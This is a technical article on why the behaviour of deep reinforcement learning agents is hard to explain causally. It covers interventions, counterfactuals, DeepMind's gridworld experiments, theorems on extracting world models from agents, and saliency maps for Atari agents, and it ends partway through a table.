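# Deep reinforcement learning agents as subjects of causal analysis: what makes their behaviour hard to explain

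## Deep reinforcement learning and causal explanation: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated maze, and a number called the reward measures how well each step went. Training changes the agent to increase its total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, it does this by adjusting the numerical weights of a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple thresholds. The weights start out random, and nobody writes the rule that the finished network follows, so anyone who wants to know the rule has to work it out afterwards.

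Causal analysis can explain why an agent took an action by identifying which factors, had they been different, would have led to another action. To do this, an analyst needs a model of what depends on what, and usually an experiment as well.

### The loop, written as equations

At each time step, the environment is in some state, meaning the full condition of the game or maze, and the agent receives an observation of it, such as the pixels on a screen. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, Murphy (2024) also gives the agent an internal state, which the agent updates with each new observation and uses to choose its next action. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes and remembers to an action, or to a probability for each possible action.

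The aim of training is a high return, the sum of rewards over an episode (one game, say, or one trip through the maze). Later rewards usually count for less. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network design on seven games for the Atari 2600, an old home console, and defined the return from step $t$ as

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

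where $r$ is the change in the game score, $T$ is the step at which the game ends and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, typically a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point scored 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored at once.

An agent's observation often leaves out part of the state, which is called partial observability. A single frame of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) describes an agent that must get from an office to a printer in a building where different places look the same. Any fixed rule that chooses the next move from the current view alone takes, on average, an infinite number of steps to reach the printer. Agents therefore need memory. Mnih and colleagues gave their network a very short memory by feeding it the last four frames together. Other designs use recurrent layers,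 whose activations carry over from one step to the next.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a technical report from the AI company DeepMind, put the whole loop into four equations:

$$w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \omega) \qquad o_t = O(w_t, \omega)$$
$$m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t, \omega) \qquad a_t = A(m_t, \omega)$$

Here $w$ is the world state, $o$ the observation, $m$ the agent's memory, $a$ its action, and $\omega$ the random seed, which is the number a program uses to generate everything in it that appears random. Together, $\omega$ and the starting point determine the rest of the episode.

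These equations form a structural causal model. In the definition that Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, take over from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, such a model has four parts: background variables $U$ that come from outside, variables $V$ that the model accounts for, a probability distribution over $U$, and for each variable in $V$ a function

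$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

of its direct causes $pa_i$ (its "parents") and some of the background variables. The arrow matters. If somebody forces a different action at step 5, the world state at step 6 can change, and the world state at step 5 cannot. According to *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018), any partially observable decision process can take this form once it has a policy, with the policy as the mechanism that generates the actions. Replacing one policy by another is then an intervention like any other.

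The four equations do not include reward, which is usually right for a trained agent. Once training stops, the weights no longer change, so reward affects the agent's behaviour only if the designers include it in the observation. Saying that the agent did something "to get the reward" is shorthand for a claim about how past rewards shaped its weights.

The same scheme covers a language model. The observation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or fragment of a word.

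### Seeing, doing and imagining

Causal questions come in three kinds, and evidence that answers one kind may be no help with another. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate them with a driver who brakes hard. An example for an agent is a gridworld (a board of square tiles) like one in the DeepMind report, with a reward pill and some lava tiles. In this example, two paths lead onward, one left and one right.

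| Question | Notation | The driver | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(y \mid x)$ | How often do drives with hard braking end in an accident? | When lava lies on the left, how often does the agent go right? |
| Intervention | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | If I brake hard now, will I avoid an accident? | If I put lava on the left, how often will the agent go right? |
| Counterfactual | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | Was it the hard braking that prevented this accident? | The agent went right just now. Would it have gone left without the lava? |

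People brake hard when something has already gone wrong, so hard braking and accidents occur together even though braking prevents accidents. Correlations in an agent's behaviour can mislead in the same way. If the program that builds the levels tends to put the pill on the side away from the lava, an agent that chases pills and ignores lava will seem to be avoiding the lava. The level builder is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together without either causing the other.

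The expression $do(X = x)$ denotes an outside intervention that sets $X$ to $x$. It replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. For example, placing lava on the left by hand, regardless of what the level builder intended for the pill, removes the dependence between the lava and the pill.

A counterfactual needs more than this because it concerns one particular episode. The procedure in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) is to infer which background values could have produced what happened, make the change, and solve the equations again with those same values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) applies this procedure to recorded episodes to construct the whole episode that a different policy would have produced with the same background values.

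However, the luck may not be recoverable, even from unlimited data. Suppose a robot can turn left or right, and each turn succeeds half the time. In one model, a coin toss decides whether the whole floor is slippery, so either both turns would work or neither would. In another, the toss decides which side is slippery, so exactly one turn would work. The robot makes only one turn per episode, and both models predict the same success rate for each turn, so no number of trials can distinguish them. But if the robot turns left and falls, the first model implies that turning right would certainly have failed too, while the second implies that it would certainly have worked. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) makes the general point that when the environment or the policy is random, different equations can reproduce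 the same behaviour but imply different counterfactuals.

With a simulator, an analyst can try to answer a counterfactual question by rerunning the episode from its recorded random seed, but the answer may depend on how the simulator is written. The code determines which random number decides which event, so two simulators with identical probabilities but different code could give different answers. This probably matters little for most questions about an agent, since its network is the same in both simulators. It matters more when the outcome depends on chance in the environment.

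### A causal graph with nothing hidden

Neural networks seem to lack the usual obstacle in causal research, which is not knowing which variables influence which. An epidemiologist has to guess, but anyone with a network's files has its complete causal graph. From the layer sizes that Mnih and colleagues give, their Atari network has roughly 680,000 weights and 9,248 internal units between the screen and the output. A researcher can print every weight, record every unit's activation on every frame, and set any weight or activation to any value. That network is tiny by current standards, but the same is possible in principle for larger ones.

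Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in an obvious sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about a neural network, but that these facts bring no understanding. A list of the roughly three million multiplications behind one decision of the Atari network explains why the paddle moved left only in the sense that the paths of all the air molecules explain a storm. Geiger and colleagues also make the comparison with weather, but add that a network is a much better object of study because researchers can measure and change its smallest parts exactly.

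So what is missing? Partly, a small set of variables in which to state the behaviour. "The agent turns to the side where the pill is" uses two: the side of the pill and the turn. Neither exists as such in the network. Each is a high-level variable, a quantity that a person can name and compute from many low-level ones. The theory of causal abstraction lays down when a sentence of this kind counts as a correct account of the network and when it is merely a nice story. Write $L$ for the detailed model, $H$ for the simple one, $\tau$ for the map that computes high-level values from low-level ones, and $\omega_H$ for the map that turns each low-level intervention $i$ into its high-level counterpart. In its simplest form, for models with one solution each, the requirement is

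$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega_H(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ under consideration. In words: intervene on the network and then summarise, or summarise and then intervene on the simple model, and the result must be the same. This is interventional consistency. If moving the pill flips the turn, and repainting the floor does not, the pill sentence has passed two tests. If repainting the floor flips the turn, it has failed.

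Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers measure how often they pass. They run the network on two inputs, copy the activations that supposedly carry a variable from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the simple model predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the share of successes as a measure of how good the abstraction is, with 100 per cent meaning it is exact. The score depends heavily on which interventions are tested. If the analyst had always moved the pill and repainted the floor together, the explanations "it turns toward the pill" and "it turns by the colour of the floor" would both have scored perfectly.

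Researchers also lack interventions that keep the input realistic. Pixels are easy to set, but almost every way of setting them produces an image that the game would never show. To shift the ball in Pong, one has to erase it and redraw it in all four frames that the network receives, along a path that a ball could have taken. Otherwise the input is unlike anything in the network's training, and the network's reaction may be weak evidence of how it plays. Interventions on internal activations have the same problem, but it is harder to notice because nobody can tell by looking at 256 numbers that their combination is impossible.

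### Where the difficulty comes from

Five features of deep reinforcement learning agents produce this situation, and each gets in the analyst's way differently.

- Observations have very many dimensions. Four grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels make 28,224 values, none of which means anything alone.
- The network learns its own representation, the pattern of activations by which it encodes the input. Mnih and colleagues supplied no hand-designed visual features, and the 256 units of their last hidden layer came without labels. Geiger and colleagues add that concepts tend to spread over overlapping groups of units, so a change to one unit can disturb several concepts at once.
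- One function serves all states (function approximation). Older methods could store a separate entry for each situation, and an analyst could look the entry up. Mnih and colleagues call a separate estimate for each sequence of screens "totally impractical" and use a single set of weights for everything, so an adjustment made because of one screen also shifts the response to others.
- Actions shape later observations. In the common Atari set-up that *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes, the agent acts on every fourth frame and a game can last 30 minutes, or 27,000 decisions. A different move at decision 40 can alter all the screens after it, and the points it earns or loses may come thousands of steps later.
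- The agent produces its own training data. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, if moving left currently looks best, the training samples come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen, and when the preference switches to the right, so do the data.

An agent's own behaviour can introduce confounding into the data it learns from. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), points to research on "policy confounding", in which narrow exploration strengthens misleading correlations. For example, an agent that always reaches the exit through the corridor with the blue wall has only seen the exit next to a blue wall. Even if the designer made wall colour and exit location independent across the mazes, the two will be correlated in the agent's experience. Checking the maze design for confounders is therefore not enough to rule them out.

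These features also make each other harder to deal with. A long chain of actions would be manageable if each observation consisted of a few named quantities, as in many textbook problems. When the observations are pixels, researchers have to decide which differences matter before they can even describe how two episodes differ.

### What a student of animals would envy

Psychologists have long put rats in T-shaped mazes to find out what guides their turns. Each run changes the rat slightly, because it learns something or gets tired, and the experimenter can't restore its earlier state to see what it would have done with the food on the other side.

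Researchers can routinely rerun a simulated agent's episodes and intervene in them. The simulator that Déletang and colleagues describe can reset an episode to its start, run it forwards or rewind it, swap the random seed, or change something at a chosen step and run a new branch from there. The agent's weights stay frozen, so it carries nothing over from one trial to the next. Rerunning an episode with the same seed reproduces it step for step, so if the analyst changes one thing, any later difference results from that change. Researchers can also force events that the agent and environment would never produce on their own, such as a lava tile appearing beside the agent mid-episode. They have to simulate these branches separately, because ordinary episodes contain no data on what follows such events.

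An analyst does not have these powers over a robot in a real room, where there is no random seed to fix and no way to rewind events. Déletang and colleagues mention this case, and also proprietary systems whose owners restrict the use of the simulator. In both cases, the analyst has to draw inferences from similar agents or from records, and so is left with the uncertainty about luck seen in the slippery floor example. Even with full control of a simulator, the analyst still has to come up with hypotheses. Déletang and colleagues consider finding the right hypotheses and experiments to be the main challenge of their method, and they describe it as labour-intensive.

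### An action, a disposition, a training history

"Why did the agent do that?" can be a question about a single action, such as why it turned right at step 12 of a particular game. The right evidence for this is a counterfactual replay, which keeps the same seed and the same history up to step 12 but changes one thing. The answer holds for that moment and may not carry over to the next game. It can also mislead when there were two sufficient reasons. If lava blocked the left path and the pill lay on the right, the agent would still have turned right if only the lava were removed or only the pill were moved, but it would have turned left if both were changed. Sometimes the agent turned right by luck. If the policy gave 51 per cent to right and 49 per cent to left, there is no deep reason for the turn, and replaying step 12 with new seeds will show this.

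The question may instead be about a standing disposition, such as whether the agent avoids lava in general. One replay is weak evidence for this, and a vivid one can mislead because people tend to generalise from it. Better evidence comes from repeating an intervention over many episodes with different seeds, with the suspected cause set at random. Déletang and colleagues typically based their estimates on 1,000 rollouts (simulated runs). For a probability near one half, this gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is easily small enough to tell an agent that follows the pill from one that ignores it. However, a mistake that occurs once in 5,000 episodes will most likely not show up at all in 1,000 runs. Any disposition is also relative to a range of environments, so an agent may avoid lava in every maze of the test set but fail to do so in a larger one. Researchers can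 also intervene on internal activations to learn what inside the network carries the disposition.

Experiments on the finished agent cannot show how training produced the disposition, because the cause lies in the data, the rewards and the order in which they came. To find it, the analyst has to change the mazes or the reward, train again and compare the results. The analyst also cannot tell from the training conditions alone what an agent learned. If the floor colour always matched the side the pill was on, the agent might have learned to follow either the colour or the pill, and the analyst has to test the agent to find out which.

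Training experiments compare whole training runs, which take a lot of computation, so researchers often do only a few. Déletang and colleagues compared two agents in one of their mazes, one trained with floor and pill always matched and the other with all combinations. The two behaved very differently when the researchers separated floor from pill, and the training mazes are by far the most likely reason. But with only one network per condition, nobody can say how much two networks trained in the same mazes would have differed because of their random starting weights. Measuring that would take several runs per condition, and even for the small Atari networks of 2013, each run took 10 million frames.

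## Gridworld agents: six questions when the relevant variables are known

An agent's behaviour is easiest to explain when the analyst can name everything in its world. Déletang and colleagues built six such cases with Pycolab, an engine for simple tile games. The agent moves one square at a time in four directions, and the board contains only things the analyst can name, such as pills, keys, doors, walls and two types of floor.

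The agents were ordinary deep reinforcement learning agents. Three convolutional layers processed the board, a recurrent layer of 128 units served as memory, and the output was a probability for each move. The researchers left the recurrent layer out of one agent in the memory test. They treated every agent as a black box, and assumed that the analyst knows nothing about how an agent was trained but can compare it with other trained agents.

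The analyst first runs the agent in a test maze and interferes with it to get ideas, then picks a few variables, usually with two values each, and draws by hand which could cause which. The analyst estimates the probabilities from simulator rollouts, typically 1,000, then queries the finished model and should check its answers in the simulator. The researchers started from a flat prior for each probability, which for a yes-or-no outcome amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts. An agent that succeeds in all 250 trials therefore gets an estimate of 251/252, or 0.996. This figure appears often in the results and probably means that the agent never failed in those trials, though 250 trials without a failure cannot rule out a true failure rate of 1 per cent.

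### The grass-sand maze

The agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, and a reward pill lies at the end of the left or the right arm. The floor is either grass or sand. In the ordinary version of this maze, the pill is always on the left when the floor is grass and always on the right when it is sand. (The text of the DeepMind report reverses this pairing, but the results fit only the version given here.) Agent A learned only in these ordinary mazes, while agent B learned in all four combinations of floor and pill location. Both find the pill nearly every time in the ordinary mazes, and the analyst has to work out whether each agent uses the pill or the floor to choose an arm.

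The causal model has four variables. $R$ is the side of the reward, $F$ the floor, $T$ the arm in which the agent ends up, and $C$ whatever ties floor and pill together when the program builds a maze. $C$ causes $R$ and $F$, and each of these may cause $T$. Nobody observes $C$, but this does no harm, because $C$ can influence the turn only through the floor or the pill. If the analyst compares only mazes with the same floor, any remaining link between pill and turn must be the pill's own effect. Let $p_g$ be the probability that the agent goes left when the pill is on the left and the floor is grass, and $p_s$ the same probability for sand. Averaging over the two floors, each weighted by how common it is, gives the adjustment formula:

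$$P(T=l \mid do(R=l)) = p_g\,P(\text{grass}) + p_s\,P(\text{sand})$$

The ordinary conditional probability looks almost the same:

$$P(T=l \mid R=l) = p_g\,P(\text{grass} \mid R=l) + p_s\,P(\text{sand} \mid R=l)$$

The two cases differ only in their weights. If the analyst observes the pill on the left, the floor must be grass, so sand has weight 0. If the analyst places the pill on the left, this doesn't change how likely the floor is to be sand, so sand has a weight of about one half.

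To use the adjustment formula, the analyst therefore has to know how often the agent goes left when the pill is on the left and the floor is sand. The ordinary mazes contain no such episode, and a million more of them would not contain one either. The data lack overlap, meaning that some combination of values which the comparison needs never occurs. Suppose the agent goes left in 0.996 of the grass mazes. The missing probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so all that observation establishes is

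$$0.498 \le P(T=l \mid do(R=l)) \le 0.998$$

An agent that ignores the pill and one that follows it perfectly are both consistent with this range. Software can hide this uncertainty by filling in the missing probability. With no episodes to count, a flat prior sets it to 0.5, and the formula then gives 0.748 for both agents. That figure looks like a finding, even though part of it comes from the prior and not from data.

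The solution is to create the missing episodes. The researchers drew one of the matched mazes, set the floor at random, decided at random whether to move the pill to the other arm, and let the agent run.

| What the analyst does | What the agent does | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the pill on the left | Goes left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Sees the pill on the right | Goes right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
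| Puts the pill on the left | Goes left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Puts the pill on the right | Goes right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Sets the floor to grass | Goes left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Sets the floor to sand | Goes right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Agent B follows the pill and ignores the floor, while agent A responds to the floor and ignores the pill. Agent A goes left with a probability of about 0.996 on grass and 0.013 on sand, wherever the pill is. The 0.536 is roughly the average of these two probabilities. Equal weights give 0.505, and the difference is probably sampling noise, since grass in 53 per cent of the episodes would account for it.

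Moving the pill at random would show that agent A does not follow it, even if the analyst has never thought of the floor, because random placement breaks the links between the pill and everything that usually goes with it. Finding out what the agent does follow takes a hypothesis, and Déletang and colleagues warn that this can be much harder. An analyst who has only recorded episodes to work with is worse off, because the adjustment formula corrects only for factors that the analyst has named and measured.

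### A push to the opposite wall

An agent that acts on a cue it saw many steps ago may have stored the information in its own memory or in its environment, as people do when they tie a knot in a handkerchief to remind themselves of something.

In the memory maze, a grass or sand tile at the start indicates whether the reward is at the left or the right end. The agent sees only the tiles next to it, so it can no longer see the cue when it has to turn. Agent a has a recurrent layer. Agent b has no internal memory, yet it reaches the correct end in 99.0% of episodes with a grass cue and 97.7% of those with a sand cue. It walks along the wall on the reward's side, so the wall next to it at the end of the corridor is enough to indicate which way to turn.

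Agent a also walks on the side of the reward, so the two strategies look the same in recorded episodes. Cue and position match in at least 98 per cent of episodes for both agents, a slightly milder form of the overlap problem. The researchers therefore pushed each agent to the opposite wall when it was near the end of the corridor. Agent a still reached the correct end with probability 0.996, while agent b did so with probability 0.107 after a grass cue and 0.004 after a sand cue.

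These low figures are better evidence than scores near one half would have been, because an agent merely confused by the push would still have been right about half the time. Agent b went to the wrong end almost every time, as expected if it used the wall as its memory. The result for agent a shows only that it does not rely on the wall. In a richer world, an agent could use other parts of its environment as memory, for example by moving an object, and each suspected use would need its own intervention.

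### The key and the door

The push blocked the route from the cue to the turn through the agent's position, and showed whether another route remained. Researchers can also measure the influence along a single route, called a path-specific effect.

In the key-door room, the reward lies behind a door that is open or closed at random, and the room contains a key. Let $D$ be the state of the door, $K$ whether the agent takes the key, and $R$ whether it gets the reward. A closed door affects the reward directly by blocking the way, and may also affect it indirectly if the agent takes the key because the door is closed. Agent A was trained with open and closed doors. Agent B was trained only with closed doors and takes the key even when the door is open. Both agents almost always get the reward (0.977 and 0.991).

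Déletang and colleagues estimated each link by intervention and chained the two together:

$$f(D=d) = \sum_{k} P(R=1 \mid do(K=k))\,P(K=k \mid do(D=d))$$

For agent A, the success rate is 0.979 if the analyst makes sure that it has the key and 0.497 if the analyst makes sure that it does not. It takes the key with probability 0.998 when the door is closed and 0.513 when the door is open. So

$$f(\text{closed}) = 0.979 \times 0.998 + 0.497 \times 0.002 = 0.978$$
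$$f(\text{open}) = 0.979 \times 0.513 + 0.497 \times 0.487 = 0.744$$

and the effect along the path is the difference, 0.234. For agent B it is 0.001, because agent B takes the key in more than 99 per cent of episodes either way. The researchers conclude that the door influences the reward through the key in agent A and not in agent B.

The 0.744 describes a hypothetical case in which agent A decides about the key as if the door were open, while the real door is open only about half the time. It differs from the agent's success rate with open doors, which is 0.995. If the real door is open, the key makes no difference and the effect along this path is close to zero. If the real door is closed, an agent that skips the key half the time will fail about half the time, and the effect is close to 0.5. The reported 0.234 is roughly the average of the two. Chaining average effects hides the fact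 that the key matters only when the door is closed, and with longer chains this could badly mislead an analyst.

The researchers say that agent A apparently picks up the key only if the door is closed, which does not fit the figure of 0.513. Perhaps the agent often walks over the key by accident.

### Three shorter tests

**Generalisation.** A high test score is weak evidence of generalisation if the test levels are like the training levels. One agent trained with the reward anywhere in a square room, and another with the reward only in the southern quadrant. When tested with rewards in the south, they scored 0.988 and 0.965 respectively. When Déletang and colleagues moved the reward around the room, the first agent stayed at about 0.99 everywhere, while the second fell to 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. They remark that performance drops with distance from the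 south, but east and west are equally far from it, so distance alone can't explain the results. The obvious next step would be to split the room into smaller areas.

**Counterfactuals without a simulator.** An unknown agent goes through the one open gate into a room with a red and a green pill, and takes the red one. The analyst wants to know whether it would have taken red in the identical room behind the other gate, but cannot replay the episode. The researchers therefore trained one agent to like red and one to like green, and gave each type a prior probability of one half. After a single red choice, the unknown agent is a red-lover with probability 0.996, and it would have chosen red behind the other gate with probability 0.992. These probabilities are high almost entirely because the analysis assumes that only these two types exist. The model cannot represent an agent that takes whichever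 pill is nearer, so the 0.992 would not be valid for it.

**Leader and imitator.** Two agents in a corridor, one red and one blue, step left or right at the same moment. One picks its direction at random and the other copies it, with occasional random moves. Watching them never reveals which is which, because both hypotheses predict the same joint behaviour, so the probability that blue leads stays at 0.5. The analyst therefore forces red to go left. If blue goes right, the probability that blue leads rises to 0.823, because a leader goes right half the time and an imitator would do so only through an occasional random move. If blue goes left, the probability falls to 0.361. One intervention is weak evidence, but a second one with blue again going right would raise the probability to about 0.96.

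### What behaviour could reveal in principle

In these tests the analyst learned one fact at a time. With unlimited interventions, the analyst could learn much more. Two theorems show that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent would then determine a model of its environment.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment whose variables form a causal network. Someone intervenes on the environment, for instance by fixing a variable at some value, either always or with a certain probability. The agent is told what the intervention was and chooses a policy. Its regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If the regret is zero for every such intervention, then except in some finely tuned environments, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and all the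 probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. With a small regret $\delta$, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may drop out of the graph. Conversely, anyone with a good causal model can use it to compute low-regret policies.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Here is an invented example. An agent decides whether to take an umbrella, which is worth 1 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, compared with leaving it at home. The analyst wants to know the probability $p$ of rain if somebody makes the sky cloudy. So the analyst announces a lottery: with probability $q$ the sky will be cloudy, and otherwise somebody will keep the day dry. The umbrella's expected advantage is

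$$q(2p-1) - (1-q) = 2pq - 1$$

A perfect agent leaves the umbrella at home while $q$ is below $1/(2p)$ and takes it above that. If it switches at $q = 0.625$, then $p$, the probability of rain under clouds, is 0.8. The analyst repeats this for a clear sky, with guaranteed rain as the alternative. If the probability of rain is then 0.1, clouds cause rain. The analyst infers both probabilities from the agent's choices, so the agent never has to state them. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables to measure how the recovery errors depend on the agent's regret.

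The result assumes that the decision does not affect anything in the environment that the utility depends on. This excludes every maze in this section, because an agent in a maze changes its own situation with every step. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. A later paper claims this extension in its title, which appears in the reference list of *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026). The result also assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment works, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn.

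The theorem's strongest assumption is that the agent is robust to interventions on all the variables, including those it cannot see. Agent A in the grass-sand maze fails after a single intervention. Agents that plan with an explicitly learned model of their environment are not much better. In the tests in *stable-worldmodel* (2026), planning success dropped sharply for most models even under mild perturbations. The theorem may therefore apply to few existing agents. Even when it does apply, the analyst has to know the variables and the utility function beforehand.

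Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal and leave the environment as it is. This brings the theory closer to mazes, because actions now have consequences. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and accepts instructions made of up to $n$ subgoals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every instruction, its chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible. Then its policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$ (the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state), with

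$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$, $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.075.

To extract the estimate of how often action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the analyst offers the agent bets. The agent must return to $s$ and take action $a$ a total of $n$ times, and it can aim to reach $s'$ either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. Each goal requires a different opening move, so the first step shows which one the agent has chosen. As the analyst raises $r$, a perfect agent switches from the second goal to the first at the median number of successes. If $n$ is 100 and the agent switches near $r = 70$, the transition probability is about 0.7.

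Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, but the average error was still low and shrank as the goals got deeper, about as the theorem predicts. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is competent only at goals it must reach in the very next step, its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal at those goals.

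Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is competent across all goals. They prove that, for any $\delta$ below 1, an agent that is less than optimal and chooses its moves from the current state and goal alone will miss the bound on some deep enough goal. This is a fair criticism of the premise as stated, but it is weaker than it seems, because the theorem they criticise also covers agents that use their history, and its proof needs competence at only $n$ particular goals. Lu and colleagues propose certifying single transitions instead, with a tighter error bound when $\delta$ is small. However, their procedure takes the true transition probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it, so it can be used to audit an agent in a known environment but not to discover an unknown one.

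The 2025 theorem also assumes a deterministic agent that observes its whole environment, whereas the DeepMind agents sampled their moves and, in the memory maze, saw only the adjacent tiles. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. For stochastic agents, the result requires $\delta$ below one half and the estimates are worse. Cifuentes also notes that the number of goals of depth $n$ grows doubly exponentially with $n$, and gives a version that requires far fewer goals.

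The phrase "contains a world model" is easy to overinterpret. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" has no settled meaning and that people apply it even to plain policies. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but they do not claim that the agent uses one to plan. An analyst who has recovered all the transition probabilities knows a lot about the maze but may still not know how the agent picks its moves. The procedure also recovers the true environment, up to an error, whereas the explanation of a failure often lies in what the agent has got wrong. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own, possibly mistaken, model if its choices are nearly optimal according to that model, but the analyst then has to assume that the agent has such a model.

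Most importantly for the gridworlds, the extraction needs an agent that takes instructions. Agent A in the grass-sand maze has one fixed habit, and we cannot offer it a bet. If two agents would make the same choices in every situation, no behavioural test can distinguish them, however differently they work inside. Distinguishing them requires intervening on their networks' internal activations.

### Which limits get worse outside the gridworld

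Guessing the right variables is the laborious part of the method. Déletang and colleagues could tell by eye that the floor was a relevant variable in the grass-sand maze, but they do not expect this to work in general and see no clear way to automate it. They also report sample sizes without confidence intervals, and warn that estimates from limited samples could understate the probability of failure.

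Guessing the relevant variables is much harder when agents are trained on images, because they can rely on any correlated feature of the picture, including features that have no name, whereas a gridworld maze has only a handful of candidates. Separating overlapping features is also harder, because each new two-valued feature doubles the number of combinations. Ten such features make 1,024 combinations, which would take 256,000 rollouts at 250 per combination, the number used in the grass-sand maze. Analysts can avoid most of these rollouts by varying one suspected feature at a time and letting the others vary at random, but they will then miss an agent that responds only to two features together.

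The work and the need for automation both grow with the number of candidate variables. Sampling error does not depend on the number of pixels, so a thousand rollouts estimate a yes-or-no outcome as precisely in a video game as in a maze, although each rollout takes more compute in the game. Confidence intervals would be easy to add, but they would not account for the possibility that the causal model lacks a variable, which becomes more likely as observations get richer.

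Network size may matter least. The method doesn't require examining the network's internals, so a billion weights are no harder to handle than a hundred thousand, except that a larger network can have learned more rules, each for its own set of situations. Déletang and colleagues say their method also applies to GPT-3, a large language model, and expect the bigger challenge there to be finding the right hypotheses, abstractions and interventions.

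## Breakout and Space Invaders: changing pixels or changing the game

To find candidate variables for an agent that plays from pixels, researchers usually use a saliency map, a heatmap of how much the network's output depends on each part of the image. They lay it over the game screen and infer from the highlighted parts what the agent was attending to. The maps are easy to make and look convincing, so researchers can trust them too readily.

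### Three ways to make a heatmap

The simplest method defines the saliency of a pixel $x_i$ for an output $f$ as the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The Jacobian is the table of these derivatives for all outputs and all pixels, and calculating it takes little compute. For Atari agents, however, Jacobian maps tend to be hard to read, because the change that moves the output fastest often has no physical meaning.

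Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred small patches instead. Let $I_t$ be the current frame, $A(I_t)$ a blurred copy of it, and $M(i,j)$ a soft round mask that is close to 1 at position $(i,j)$ and fades to 0 around it. The altered frame is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1-M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Near $(i,j)$ the blurred copy takes over, and elsewhere the frame stays as it was. The saliency of that spot is

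$$S(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\|^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames with only the latest one altered. Greydanus and colleagues applied the blur at every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 blurs for an 80 by 80 frame. They preferred a blur to a grey square because a square adds edges that the network may react to. Blurring the ball in Pong mostly makes its position less certain.

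If a blur raises all $n$ logits by the same amount $c$, the formula gives a saliency of $nc^2/2$, even though the action probabilities do not change. In principle, then, a patch can have high saliency without influencing what the agent does. Greydanus and colleagues used the logits because they gave sharper maps.

The third method works with whole objects. Iyer and colleagues find the objects by template matching, the computer vision technique on which their maps are based, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They then paint over an object in the background colour and record how much this changes the network's estimate of the return from each action.

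With all three methods, the analyst either changes pixels and observes the output or calculates the effect of a tiny change. A saliency map is therefore already the result of interventions, so its weakness must come from something other than a lack of experiments.

### Where the intervention enters

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, located the weakness with a causal graph. Slightly simplified, it is

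$$\text{game state} \xrightarrow{\;F\;} \text{pixels} \to \text{network} \to \text{logits} \to \text{action} \to \text{next game state}$$

The game state holds the positions of the ball, the paddle and every brick, and $F$ is the code that draws the screen from it. A saliency method intervenes from outside the game by changing the pixels directly. When it blurs the ball, the game's memory still holds the ball's exact position, but the screen shows a smudge that $F$ would never draw and that did not appear in the network's training.

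Atrey and colleagues distinguish three classes of intervention by what changes along with the pixels.

| Class | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Stays the same | Stays the same | Adding noise that no person would notice but that changes the network's output |
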